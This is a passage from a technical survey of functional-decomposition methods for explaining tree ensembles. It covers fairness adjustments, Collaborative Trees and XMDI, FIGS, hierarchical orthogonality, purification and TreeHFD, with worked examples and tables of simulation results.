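The decomposition can also be used to change a model after training. Suppose a model should not use a person's sex. Training it without that input may not help because, as *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes, models can effectively reconstruct a forbidden attribute from neutral ones. Hiabu and colleagues train with the attribute and then drop every component that includes it. Under marginal identification, this is the same as averaging the predictions over the attribute as if it were unrelated to the other inputs.

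They tested this on simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Everyone earned one unit per weekly hour, and men received 20 units more. The expected gap is therefore 30 units, of which 10 come from longer hours and 20 from sex itself. They repeated the test on the Adult dataset, which records whether people have high incomes. The table gives the median difference between men's and women's predictions:

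| Data | Full model | Retrained without sex | Components with sex dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated salaries | 29.79 | 29.79 | 10.57 |
| Adult | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the simulation, retraining changed nothing because hours still gave the model information about sex. Dropping the components left a difference of roughly 10 units due to hours, which Hiabu and colleagues treat as legitimate. The method is not meant to make the two groups' average predictions equal.

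The justification for the reduced model depends on a causal assumption. The protected attribute may influence the other inputs, and all of them may influence the outcome, but the other inputs must not influence the protected attribute. Under this assumption, the reduced model gives the expected output if someone set the other inputs from outside. The assumption is plausible when the protected attribute is sex and the other input is working hours. It would be wrong if the protected attribute were religion and the other input were country of birth, since country of birth influences religion. Hiabu and colleagues consider the assumed structure realistic in many fairness problems, but note that the true structure is usually unknown, as it is for the Adult data.

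Insurers have developed the same calculation for prices. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) justifies it with a similar causal argument, and mentions that averaging over a different distribution of the protected attribute can keep prices unbiased. The correlated AND tree shows why this may be necessary. If its output is the expected claim and $x_2$ is the protected attribute, dropping the components with $x_2$ leaves a price of 0.5 when $x_1$ is high and 0 when it is low. The average price is then 0.25, although the average claim is 0.4. Calculating the price as if $x_2$ were high for 80 percent of customers would raise the average price to 0.4.

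### Predictions where there are no data

The main objection to these components, as with partial dependence, is that they rely on predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) raised this objection to permutation importance, and Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) renewed it in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Bénard (2025) applies it to interventional SHAP in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*. An ensemble that predicts new cases accurately may still be wrong in regions with almost no data, and its explanation can then misrepresent the patterns in the data.

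When the two inputs of the AND tree are always equal, a stump on $x_1$ makes the same predictions. Under marginal identification, when both inputs are high, the stump has a main effect of 1/2 for $x_1$ and no interaction, while the AND tree has main effects of 0 and an interaction of 1/2. This difference comes entirely from the models' predictions for one high and one low input, a combination that never occurs. Hiabu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of arbitrariness in SHAP values and cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited it to hide a model's use of protected attributes.

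They answer that any explanation that avoids extrapolation can, like the observational rule, credit inputs that the model does not use. They therefore accept extrapolation and report every interaction. This prevents hidden cancellation of effects, but it does not determine which components are right in the example above, where both decompositions are already complete.

In the FastPD paper, Liu and colleagues, including Hiabu and Wright, distinguish more clearly between understanding the model and learning about the process that generated the data. A user who wants to understand the model may be interested in its behavior outside the data, which the components describe correctly. For a user who wants to learn about the process, they call extrapolation a key challenge. The true partial dependence functions are then identifiable only if the inputs are independent or the user makes further assumptions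 about the function's shape. In that situation, they recommend FastPD only for exploration, alongside statistical methods designed to estimate such effects. They also suggest average local effects, which measure how the prediction changes with small changes in an input around the observed cases.

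## Collaborative Trees, 2024: dividing impurity between features and pairs

Impurity scores use only the training cases that reach each split, so they avoid the extrapolation involved in partial dependence. However, mean decrease in impurity (MDI) mixes main effects with interactions. *Analyze Additive and Interaction Effects via Collaborative Trees* (Chi, 2024) changes how the trees grow so that each decrease in impurity can be attributed to either one feature or a pair of features. The model is called Collaborative Trees, and its score is the extended mean decrease in impurity (XMDI).

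### Growing the trees together

A Collaborative Trees model is a sum of $K$ trees, usually with $K$ between 6 and 12. Each step extends one tree and then updates the residuals of the whole sum, which all the trees share. Boosting instead finishes each tree before starting the next.

The first $K$ steps split the roots of the $K$ trees, and the next $K$ steps split the nodes just below the roots. The trees can grow deeper only after that. At each step, the algorithm chooses the split that lowers the squared error most among those this order allows.

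Splitting the roots first lets every root split use all the training cases. A single tree divides its cases at every level, and 500 cases can be halved only about nine times, so the tree runs out of data if many features have separate effects.

Sibling nodes must split on the same feature. If a root splits on $x_1$ and the next step in that tree uses $x_2$, both sides of the root split on $x_2$. For two-valued features, that step fits the average residual in each of the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The algorithm treats a categorical variable coded as several 0/1 columns as one feature, with a branch for each value. It can also cut a continuous feature into bins and treat it the same way. The full method, Collaborative Trees Ensemble, fits the model to 100 bootstrap samples and averages the predictions and scores.

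### Crediting each split

XMDI gives every step a label and adds up the falls in error for each label. If $e_s$ is the mean squared residual on the training data after step $s$, then

$$\mathrm{XMDI}_{jk} = \sum_{s \text{ labelled } \{j,k\}} (e_{s-1} - e_s).$$

There are three rules for the labels:

- A root split on $x_j$ counts towards the main effect of $x_j$, written $\mathrm{XMDI}_{jj}$.
- A later split on $x_k$, directly below a split on a different feature $x_j$, counts towards the pair.
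- A split on the same feature as its parent inherits the parent's label.

For example, if a path splits on $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in turn, the first two steps count towards $x_1$, the next two towards the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the last towards the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$. There is no label for three features, so three-way effects are included in the scores of pairs. The last step might reflect an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, but it would still count towards $x_2$ and $x_3$.

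Every step has exactly one label and no step raises the training error, so the scores are never negative and add up to the total fall in training error. A feature's overall score is its main effect plus the full score of every pair that includes it.

In the AND tree with $K = 1$, the splits reduce error by the same amounts as for MDI, but XMDI assigns 1/16 to $x_1$, nothing to $x_2$ and 1/8 to the pair. The pair's score is twice the variance of the true interaction because it also includes the main effect of $x_2$.

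With two collaborating trees, $x_2$ gets a root of its own:

| Step | Feature | Remaining error | Fall in error | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of the first tree | $x_1$ | 1/8 | 1/16 | $x_1$ |
| Root of the second tree | $x_2$ | 1/16 | 1/16 | $x_2$ |
| Nodes below the first root | $x_2$ | 0 | 1/16 | the pair |

These are the correct variances. After the two root splits, the residual in each quarter of the square equals the interaction, $1/4$ or $-1/4$. Each feature's overall score is 1/8, or two thirds of the total variance, which matches its total Sobol′ index.

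### FIGS, a sum of trees with no fixed order

Growing trees jointly is not enough to get this result. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) introduced FIGS, which also grows a sum of trees on shared residuals, but in no fixed order. At each step, it considers splitting every existing leaf or starting a new tree, and makes the split that lowers the error most.

After the AND tree's first split on $x_1$, splitting the high side on $x_2$ would lower the error by 1/8, compared with 1/16 for starting a new tree on $x_2$. FIGS therefore extends the first tree and reproduces the AND tree exactly. That tree is the most compact model, but applying the XMDI labels to it would give the same wrong shares as $K = 1$.

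If the function is instead $\mathbf{1}(x_1>0.5)+\mathbf{1}(x_2>0.5)$, FIGS does separate the two features. After the split on $x_1$, a new tree on $x_2$ lowers the error by 1/4, while splitting one side of the existing tree lowers it by only 1/8.

Tan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the function is a sum of parts that use separate, independent groups of features, then with unlimited data each tree in FIGS splits only on features from one group. This shows which features act separately, but it does not divide a group's effect into main effects and interactions.

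The 2024 paper also showed that error on additive functions can fall much faster with a sum of trees than with a single tree. For a smooth additive function of ten features, the squared error of a single tree falls no faster than $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the sample size, while a suitable sum of trees can achieve $n^{-2/3}$. Halving the error would therefore take at least 64 times as much data with a single tree, but only about 2.8 times as much with the sum. The faster rate assumes that the best tree structures are already known.

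FIGS is designed to produce models that people can read. Researchers used it to build a rule for detecting neck injuries in children from data on 3,313 patients. When the rule had to catch at least 96 percent of injuries, an ordinary tree correctly cleared 1.5 percent of uninjured children and FIGS cleared 24.2 percent. A version that gave more weight to patients likely to belong to the relevant age group cleared 28.4 percent. For children under two, its three trees covered symptoms, how the injury happened, and the overall severity of the injury. The researchers caution that separating factors into trees this way need not reflect the process that generated the data. They suggest that FIGS could reduce false discoveries in searches for interactions, but they left this for future work.

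### What XMDI is meant to estimate

Chi defines the true effects that XMDI should recover by first removing what the other features can predict. For a set of features $J$, let

$$g_J = E\big[f - E(f \mid X_{\setminus J}) \,\big|\, X_J\big],$$

where $X_{\setminus J}$ stands for all features outside $J$. The target for the main effect of $x_j$ is $\mathrm{Var}(g_j)$, and the target for a pair is $\mathrm{Var}(g_{jk} - g_j - g_k)$. With independent features, these are the variances of $f_j$ and $f_{jk}$ in the functional decomposition, so dividing them by the output variance gives the Sobol′ indices.

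These targets differ from Sobol′ indices when features are correlated. Suppose the function is $5x_1 + x_3$, and the features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normal with variance 1. The irrelevant feature $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. Knowing $x_2$ helps to predict $x_1$, so the first-order variance is 16 for $x_2$ and 1 for $x_3$. The target for the main effect of $x_2$ is 0, because $x_2$ adds nothing once the other features are known. This is Chi's main argument for the targets over Sobol′ indices.

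But in the same example, the target for the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ is too large. Since $g_1 = 1.8x_1$, $g_2 = 0$ and $g_{12} = 5x_1$, it equals $3.2^2 = 10.24$, although the function is additive and does not contain $x_2$. The target for the main effect of $x_1$ is only 3.24. The algorithm would divide the effect more accurately than these targets do, because enough root splits on $x_1$ would capture its effect and leave nothing for the pair.

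Correlation also makes XMDI depend on the order of the splits again. The table shows the AND tree with two collaborating trees when each input is high half the time and both are on the same side of 0.5 in 80 percent of cases:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMDI, first root on $x_1$ | 0.160 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| XMDI, first root on $x_2$ | 0.026 | 0.160 | 0.054 |
| Target | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.066 |

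The feature that comes first gets credit for everything it can predict, including what it shares with the other feature. If each order occurs in half of the bootstrap samples, both features average 0.093, which is still more than three times the target.

### The consistency theorem

Chi proved that XMDI approaches its targets in large samples if several conditions hold. The features must be two-valued or categorical, every real effect must be strong enough to detect, and $K$ must be at least the number of main effects and at least the number of interacting pairs. The function must also satisfy a condition called tree heredity, and none of the first $2K$ steps may repeat an earlier one. Under these conditions, the root splits find all the main effects and the next steps find all the interactions, with probability approaching 1.

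The theorem formally allows some dependence between features, but very little. Let $\delta$ be the most that knowing all the other features can change the probability of any feature's value. For a function with one interaction, the variance of that interaction must exceed

$$\frac{7616\,\delta}{p_{\min}^2}\,E[f^2],$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any combination of two features' values. This probability is at most 1/4. So even if the interaction made up the whole function, $\delta$ would have to be below about 0.000008. Chi expects that a more careful proof could relax this, but for now the guarantee applies only to features that are practically independent.

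The result for pairs is also weaker than the result for main effects. Its error bound includes both the part of the function that the early steps leave unexplained and the amount by which the training error falls below the true noise level. The theorem does not show that either term disappears as the sample grows. Chi left that question for later work and tested the model's accuracy on real data.

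### Tree heredity

After the root splits, a pair of features can get credit at the next level only in a tree whose root uses one of them. The algorithm chooses roots for their main effects, so at least one feature in an interacting pair must have a main effect. The pair also needs a root that no other interaction has used, because each tree gets only one step at this level. Tree heredity requires that such a root remain for every interaction, regardless of the order in which the algorithm finds them.

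Chi gives an example in which $x_2$ interacts with both $x_3$ and $x_4$. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ have main effects, each interaction can use its own root. If $x_2$ and $x_4$ have the main effects instead, the interaction of $x_2$ and $x_4$ might use the root on $x_2$, leaving no root for the interaction of $x_2$ and $x_3$. This second case satisfies weak heredity but not tree heredity. Weak heredity is a common assumption in statistics that every interaction includes at least one feature with a main effect. Tree heredity also fails when three features all have main effects and every pair interacts, because two of the interactions could use both roots available to the third.

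The earlier example $(x_1-0.5)(x_2-0.5) + 0.5(x_3-0.5)$ violates even weak heredity. Only $x_3$ has a main effect, so splitting on $x_1$ or $x_2$ gives no real gain at a root or directly below a root that splits on $x_3$. If a spare root happened to split on $x_1$, a split on $x_2$ below it would reveal the interaction. This could easily happen with three features but is unlikely with a hundred.

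The condition for greedy trees in Tan and colleagues' earlier work on XOR is looser than weak heredity. It allows $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, with features coded as −1 and 1, even though neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ has a main effect. Collaborative Trees could also learn this function by splitting on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in turn, and would correctly label the last split with the pair $x_2$ and $x_3$. But that split is on the third level, and Chi's theorem covers only the first two.

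Another way to find interactions without main effects is to let one split combine several features. Chi (2025), in *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits*, studies splits on weighted sums of features. For an XOR of two features coded as 0 and 1, testing whether $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 0.5 lowers the variance from 1/4 to 1/6. Chi shows that the computing time needed to find the right combination must grow at least in proportion to the number of possible feature sets, which for 100 features is 4,950 pairs or 161,700 triples. To spread out this work, the method grows a tree repeatedly, each time choosing from the previous tree's splits and new random ones. But a split on $x_1 + x_2$ does not belong to a single feature, so the XMDI labels would not apply to it.

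### Simulations with a known interaction

The main test of XMDI used the function

$$5x_1 + 20(x_3-0.5)^2 + 15x_5 + 2x_9 + 10\sin\big(\pi(x_9-0.5)(x_{10}-0.5)\big)$$

plus noise with variance 1. There were 500 cases and 100 features, 95 of them irrelevant. Neighbouring features had a correlation of either 0.1 or 0.8 (before a transformation to the range from 0 to 1), and the correlation was weaker between features further apart. With independent features, the interaction of $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ would account for about 21 percent of the function's variance and the main effect of $x_9$ for about 1 percent. Chi included that small main effect so that the function would satisfy tree heredity.

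The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which each score ranked the true effects above all the false ones. The first number in each cell is for a correlation of 0.1 and the second for 0.8. MDI and conditional permutation importance give only one score per feature, so they appear only in the first column.

| Score | All five relevant features | The interacting pair | Main effects of $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ |
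|---|---|---|---|
| XMDI | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Sobol′ indices from a random forest | 93, 85 | 10, 0 | 83, 70 |
| MDI from a random forest | 100, 37 | – | – |
| Conditional permutation importance | 100, 98 | – | – |

XMDI ranked the true pair first among 4,950 pairs in every run. It was less reliable for the main effect of $x_9$, which ranked above those of all irrelevant features in only about 80 percent of runs at either correlation. This is partly because the algorithm chooses the roots before it fits the interaction, so the interaction acts as noise during that choice. With independent features, the variance of that noise would be about 19 times that of the main effect.

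The comparison with Sobol′ indices is less informative than it looks because it changes both the model and the score. The interaction gives $x_{10}$ no main effect and $x_9$ only a weak one, and random forests often miss interactions of this kind. Chi estimated the indices by random sampling with the function sobolSalt. According to RDocumentation's *sobolSalt*, estimating the indices for pairs requires $2p+2$ model evaluations per sampled point, or 202 for 100 features. Sampling error could easily change a ranking of thousands of pairs. R-universe's *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Model Outputs and Importance Measures* lists the function among methods for independent inputs, so the result at a correlation of 0.8 violates the method's assumptions.

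A fairer test would calculate several scores from the same model. The exact formula of Horiguchi and colleagues works for any sum of trees, so it could give Sobol′ indices for Collaborative Trees. Chi's comparison also leaves out the H-statistic and SHAP interaction values.

Further simulations with ten features showed how much the scores depend on $K$. With one tree, XMDI wrongly labelled $x_1$ and $x_3$ as features that act through interactions, and it appeared to underestimate $x_9$ and $x_{10}$. The same error occurred in the AND tree with $K=1$, where a main effect without its own root counted towards a pair. Dividing the features into five bins made little difference.

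At a correlation of 0.8, the interaction made up about 47 percent of the overall importance of $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, much less than at low correlation. Since a sum of two curves can approximate a product of highly correlated features, root splits can capture part of the interaction, and XMDI then counts that part as main effects.

Another simulation used a function that breaks the tree heredity condition. In it, $x_{10}$ had a weak main effect and interacted with $x_2$, $x_6$ and $x_9$, so three interactions competed for roots on one feature. With 1,000 cases, 100 features and a correlation of 0.1, XMDI ranked the three true pairs above all others in 97 percent of runs, so the condition is not always necessary in practice. But Chi notes that the weak main effect made the results more stable, and neither simulation included an interaction whose features both lacked main effects.

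### Training error and missing tests

Like MDI, XMDI uses training error, so irrelevant features can score well by chance. The risk is greater for pairs, because there are far more of them than features. Chi suggests adapting the corrections that other researchers have developed for MDI.

The method also has no significance test. In the simulations, Chi checked whether some threshold would separate true effects from false ones, but did not try to find that threshold. On real data, a user would see only a ranking, without knowing where the true interactions end. In the embryo study, the paper's main example, Chi could not say whether the apparent effect of the incubation period was real or noise.

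One could refit the model to shuffled targets, as others have done for BART and PINT, but this would be slow. Fitting one set of 11 trees to 10,000 cases with 79 features took 203 seconds on a laptop when the algorithm considered every possible update. At that rate, a full ensemble of 100 sets would take about five and a half hours, and 100 shuffled refits would take about 23 days. Considering only one randomly chosen update at each later step cut the time for one set to 21 seconds, and faster code would reduce it further.

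### Accuracy on real data

The scores are useful only if the model predicts well. Chi compared Collaborative Trees Ensemble with XGBoost and random forests on 19 regression datasets of up to 10,000 cases, tuning all three and repeating the test ten times. On each dataset, the best method scored 1, the worst scored 0, and the third scored in between according to its $R^2$. The average scores were 0.81 for Collaborative Trees, 0.60 for XGBoost and 0.24 for random forests.

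This scale exaggerates small differences. For example, the three average $R^2$ values on the medical charges data were 0.979, 0.978 and 0.978. Collaborative Trees had the highest average $R^2$ on 11 of the 19 datasets and never the lowest, but its median advantage over XGBoost was only 0.004. So restricting how the trees grow does not seem to reduce accuracy on datasets of this size. Chi did not test classification or larger datasets.

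XMDI still requires users to train this particular model. They could apply its labels to the trees of an existing XGBoost model, but a main effect that first appears below another feature's split would then count as an interaction, as in the single AND tree. The evidence for the interaction scores comes from one author's simulations, which all used sine interactions of the same form.

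## Decompositions for correlated inputs, 2004 to 2026

When features are correlated, Chi's targets for XMDI can show an interaction where the features' effects simply add. Marginal identification avoids this error, but it uses predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur. To reduce the influence of such combinations, the statistician Giles Hooker developed an alternative in a 2004 thesis and a 2007 article. His method also splits the model into a constant, main effects and interactions, but defines them by averages over the cases as they actually occur.

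### Hierarchical orthogonality

With independent inputs, every term of the functional decomposition is uncorrelated with every other term. Hierarchical orthogonality keeps only part of this requirement. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its own inputs, which is equivalent to

$$E[f_J(X_J)\mid X_I]=0 \quad \text{for every } I \subsetneq J.$$

For a pair of inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the interaction must average to zero over the cases that share a given value of $x_1$, and over those that share a given value of $x_2$. Each main effect must average to zero over all cases, but the two main effects may be correlated.

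This is enough to make the decomposition unique. Suppose a function of two inputs had two such decompositions. Both have the same total, so the difference between their interactions would equal a sum of one-input functions. But the interactions are uncorrelated with all one-input functions, so their difference would be uncorrelated with itself and must be zero. The decompositions could then differ only by moving something from one main effect to the other, which requires a function of $x_1$ that always equals a function of $x_2$. This is impossible unless one input determines something about the other with certainty.

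*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) credits Stone (1994) and Hooker with extending Hoeffding's decomposition to dependent inputs. Their theorem assumes that the inputs fill a box and that their density lies between two positive constants. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) extends the theorem to unbounded inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves a similar result under two weaker assumptions, one of which rules out cases where one group of inputs exactly determines another.

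The table shows the result for the AND tree when each input is high half the time and both are on the same side of 0.5 in 80 percent of cases:

| Inputs above 0.5 | Share of cases | Constant | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_{12}$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 | 0 |
| $x_2$ only | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0 |
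| neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |

When $x_1$ is high, the interaction is 0.1 four times out of five and −0.4 otherwise, so it averages zero. The main effects are the same as with independent inputs, but the interaction's share of the output variance falls from a third to a sixth. The variances of the terms no longer add up to the output variance of 0.24. The main effects have variance 0.0625 each and the interaction 0.04, and the remaining 0.075 comes from the correlation between the main effects.

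### The product of two correlated inputs

The product $x_1x_2$ shows how correlation can create a main effect. Let the inputs be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be $r$. The product has mean $r$. Given $x_1$, $x_2$ has mean $rx_1$ and variance $1-r^2$. The product therefore has conditional mean $rx_1^2$, and $x_2^2-1$ has conditional mean $r^2(x_1^2-1)$.

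This suggests main effects of the form $a(x_1^2-1)$ and $a(x_2^2-1)$. The interaction is what remains after subtracting them and the constant $r$. Its average at a given $x_1$ is

$$\big(r-a-ar^2\big)(x_1^2-1),$$

which is zero when $a=r/(1+r^2)$. The decomposition is therefore

$$f_j=\frac{r}{1+r^2}(x_j^2-1),\qquad f_{12}=x_1x_2-r-f_1-f_2.$$

The interaction accounts for a fraction $(1-r^2)^2/(1+r^2)^2$ of the product's variance:

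| Correlation | Coefficient of each main effect | Interaction's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1% |

For the product $x_1x_2$, marginal identification gives constant main effects of $-r$ and an interaction of $x_1x_2+r$, so the product remains an interaction whatever the correlation. The observational rule gives larger main effects, $r(x_j^2-1)$. It also gives an interaction for the sum $x_1+x_2$, whereas the Hoeffding decomposition gives none, because its terms are zero whenever terms with fewer inputs are sufficient.

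### Moving averages out of the leaves

Another approach is to read the terms of a tree ensemble directly from its leaves. Yang and colleagues begin by assigning each leaf to the set of inputs on its path and adding up the leaves for each set. The resulting terms sum to the ensemble's output, but the pair terms are not pure interactions. In the additive tree with leaf values 0, 1, 2 and 3, every path includes both inputs, so the whole function is assigned to the pair term even though the inputs do not interact.

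*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the purification procedure that Yang and colleagues use to correct this. The procedure moves the row and column averages of each term's grid into lower-order terms, starting with the highest-order terms and ending with the constant. When inputs are correlated, it weights each cell by its probability.

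For the correlated AND tree, the pair's grid starts with a 1 and three zeros. The first step subtracts the averages, 0.8 for high $x_1$ and 0 for low $x_1$, which gives $x_1$ a main effect of 0.4 or −0.4 around the constant. The next step gives $x_2$ a main effect of 0.16 or −0.16. This makes the averages for $x_1$ nonzero again, so the third step shrinks its main effect by 0.096. Each correction is 0.6 times the size of the one before, and both main effects approach 0.25 in size.

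With equal weights, a single pass is enough. Lengerich and colleagues state that for other weights the amount left to move at least halves at every step. The AND tree is a counterexample, since its factor of 0.6 is more than one half. That factor is the correlation between the two high-or-low indicators, so it approaches 1 as the inputs become more alike. In Lengerich and colleagues' tests on random grids and weights, nearly all the movement happened in the first iteration.

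Purification also changes the interpretation of earlier experiments. The genetic simulations of Wright, Ziegler and König included one scenario with only a product of two markers and another, called synergistic, that also had a separate term for each marker. After purification with equal weights, the interaction is equally strong in both scenarios, but the main effects are three times as strong in the synergistic one. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that random forests are better at recovering interactions between inputs with strong main effects, as one would expect from greedy splitting.

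The main difficulty is choosing the weights. The researchers tried equal weights, the observed frequencies and a sum of the two. In models that imitate COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the choice of weights changed the shape of the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen near 50.

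Grid size is another limit. Two inputs with 100 thresholds each form a grid of 10,201 cells, so a sample of 5,000 cases leaves more than half of them empty. The grid for a four-way interaction with as many thresholds per input would have about 104 million cells. Yang and colleagues restrict their method to trees of depth three for this reason.

### TreeHFD: a small regression for each tree

Bénard avoids the large grid by decomposing each tree separately. For each tree, the TreeHFD algorithm extends every split threshold across the whole input space. This forms a rectangular grid that is usually finer than the tree's own boxes but much coarser than a grid for the whole ensemble. TreeHFD then treats the input density as constant within each cell. Under this approximation, each tree has a unique decomposition whose terms are constant on the cells.

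The unknowns are the values of the terms in each cell. TreeHFD chooses them to minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(T(x_i)-\sum_J \eta_J(x_i)\Big)^2+\sum_J\sum_{j\in J}\sum_A q_A\,\bar\eta_{J,A}^{\,2}.$$

The first part measures how closely the sum of the terms $\eta_J$ matches the tree's prediction $T$. The second penalizes terms that are not hierarchically orthogonal. For each term and each of its inputs $j$, the cells $A$ come from the grid on the term's other inputs. Here $q_A$ is the fraction of cases in $A$, and $\bar\eta_{J,A}$ is the term's average over those cases. A main effect has no other inputs, so $A$ contains all the cases.

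The AND tree has nine unknowns: the constant, two values for each main effect and four for the interaction. With the correlated data, the values in the table above make both parts of the loss zero. The loss is quadratic in the unknowns, so minimizing it is an ordinary least-squares problem. TreeHFD solves one such problem per tree and adds up the terms.

Only inputs that a tree uses can have nonzero terms, and by default TreeHFD includes no interactions among more than two inputs. Its running time is proportional to the number of cases and can grow exponentially with tree depth. For shallow trees, the running time does not depend on the total number of inputs. For deep trees, as in random forests, TreeHFD can remove splits below a chosen depth and average the predictions there. It can also limit the interactions to sets of inputs that appear in the first few levels.

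Some cells of a grid may contain no cases, so the loss does not determine their values. TreeHFD gives each empty cell the value of its largest nonempty neighbor. A single grid for the whole ensemble would have far more empty cells, which is one reason to handle each tree separately.

Bénard proved that, for a fixed ensemble, the estimates converge to the decomposition of each tree under the cell-averaged density as the sample grows. The theorem assumes that the calculation includes all orders of interaction and the sample is independent of the training data. A second theorem compares the terms with those of the true function, and bounds the error in each by the ensemble's prediction error and the variation of the density within cells. So coarse grids can distort the terms even if the regression is exact.

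Because the trees have separate grids, hierarchical orthogonality holds exactly within each tree but only approximately for the ensemble. Interactions that cancel between trees with different thresholds may therefore leave a small remainder.

### Errors on a known function

The main simulation used six normal inputs, each pair with a correlation of 0.5, and the function

$$\sin(2\pi x_1)+x_1x_2+x_3x_4$$

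plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. Bénard fitted XGBoost models with 100 trees to 5,000 cases and applied TreeHFD to the same cases. The whole calculation took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The table gives the mean squared errors of several methods, averaged over ten repetitions. EBM is the explainable boosting machine, and glex uses marginal identification.

| Method | Target decomposition | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ with $x_2$ | $x_3$ with $x_4$ |
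|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD, XGBoost | Hoeffding | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| TreeHFD, random forest | Hoeffding | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| EBM | Hoeffding | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| TreeSHAP, XGBoost | Hoeffding | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| TreeSHAP, XGBoost | interventional | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| TreeSHAP, XGBoost | observational | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| glex, XGBoost | interventional | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

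The true interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a variance of 0.45. TreeHFD's error with XGBoost is therefore about 9 percent of that variance, while TreeSHAP's is 78 percent. Random forests gave worse results, which Bénard attributes to greedy splitting on one input at a time.

For every term in the table except the main effect of $x_2$, TreeSHAP came closer to the Hoeffding decomposition than to either of its own theoretical targets. For the main effect of $x_2$, the interventional target was closer. Bénard sees these results as evidence of a strong connection between the two methods, but has no theory to explain it. Part of the difference may come from constants, because the interventional interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ averages 1 in this example. An estimate with exactly the right shape but an average of zero would therefore have an error of 1. TreeSHAP did not get closer to the Hoeffding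 terms with more data. From 1,000 to 10,000 cases, its total error stayed between 1.20 and 1.27, while TreeHFD's fell from 0.55 to 0.14.

The total error also changed fairly little with tree depth. It was 0.34 at depth two, about 0.20 at depths four to six and 0.26 at depth seven. EBM matched TreeHFD on most terms, although it used 25,000 rounds of boosting. However, it gave small main effects to $x_5$ and $x_6$, which have no effect in the function. With 40,000 cases, the combined error for these two inputs was still 0.025 for EBM, compared with about 0.0006 for TreeHFD.

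### Nine real datasets

On real data, the true terms are unknown, so Bénard used nine datasets to test whether the estimated terms added up to the model's predictions and whether they were orthogonal. The datasets had 1,030 to 21,263 cases and 4 to 81 inputs. TreeHFD with main effects and pairs reproduced the XGBoost predictions with a squared error of 0.1 to 3 percent of the predictions' variance, so higher-order interactions mattered little in these models.

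To test orthogonality, Bénard reported the highest correlation between each interaction and one of its own main effects, for interactions with at least 1 percent of the model's variance. In the seven datasets where TreeHFD found interactions of that size, the correlation was at most 0.07 for TreeHFD and ranged from 0.13 to 0.85 for TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP's correlation reached 0.9 on power plant data, where none of TreeHFD's interactions had 1 percent of the variance. On the California housing data, the interaction between longitude and latitude had 16 percent of the model's variance according to TreeSHAP and 4 percent according to TreeHFD.

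TreeSHAP's main effects were also noisier than TreeHFD's. Bénard compared each case with the ten cases closest to it on one input and measured how much that input's main effect varied among them. This local variance averaged 2 to 20 percent of the effect's overall variance for TreeSHAP and at most 2 percent for TreeHFD. A TreeHFD main effect is a function of one input, so cases with the same value of that input get the same effect. SHAP main effects can differ between such cases because they can also contain parts of higher-order interactions, which depend on other inputs.

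These tests measure how well TreeHFD decomposes a fitted model, which may predict poorly. The model for the nutrition dataset explained only 20 percent of the variance in new data, and its decomposition includes any noise the model learned.

### An exact solution for categories

When all inputs are categorical, the cells are the categories themselves and no approximation of the density is necessary. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give explicit building blocks for this case. For two inputs that are each high or low, the building block for the interaction is

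$$\phi_{12}(x)=\frac{s(x_1)\,s(x_2)}{\Pr(x_1,x_2)},$$

where $s$ is 1 for high and −1 for low. In an average, the probability of each combination cancels the denominator. At any value of $x_1$, this leaves 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so the function is orthogonal to both main effects by construction. In the correlated AND tree, it equals 2.5 when the inputs are on the same side and −10 when they are not. Multiplying it by 0.04 gives the interaction in the earlier table, 0.1 and −0.4.

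With more categories, each building block compares one category with the last category. The coefficients come from solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per possible combination of categories, which is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations. The method needs only the model's predictions and the distribution of the inputs, so it works for any model.

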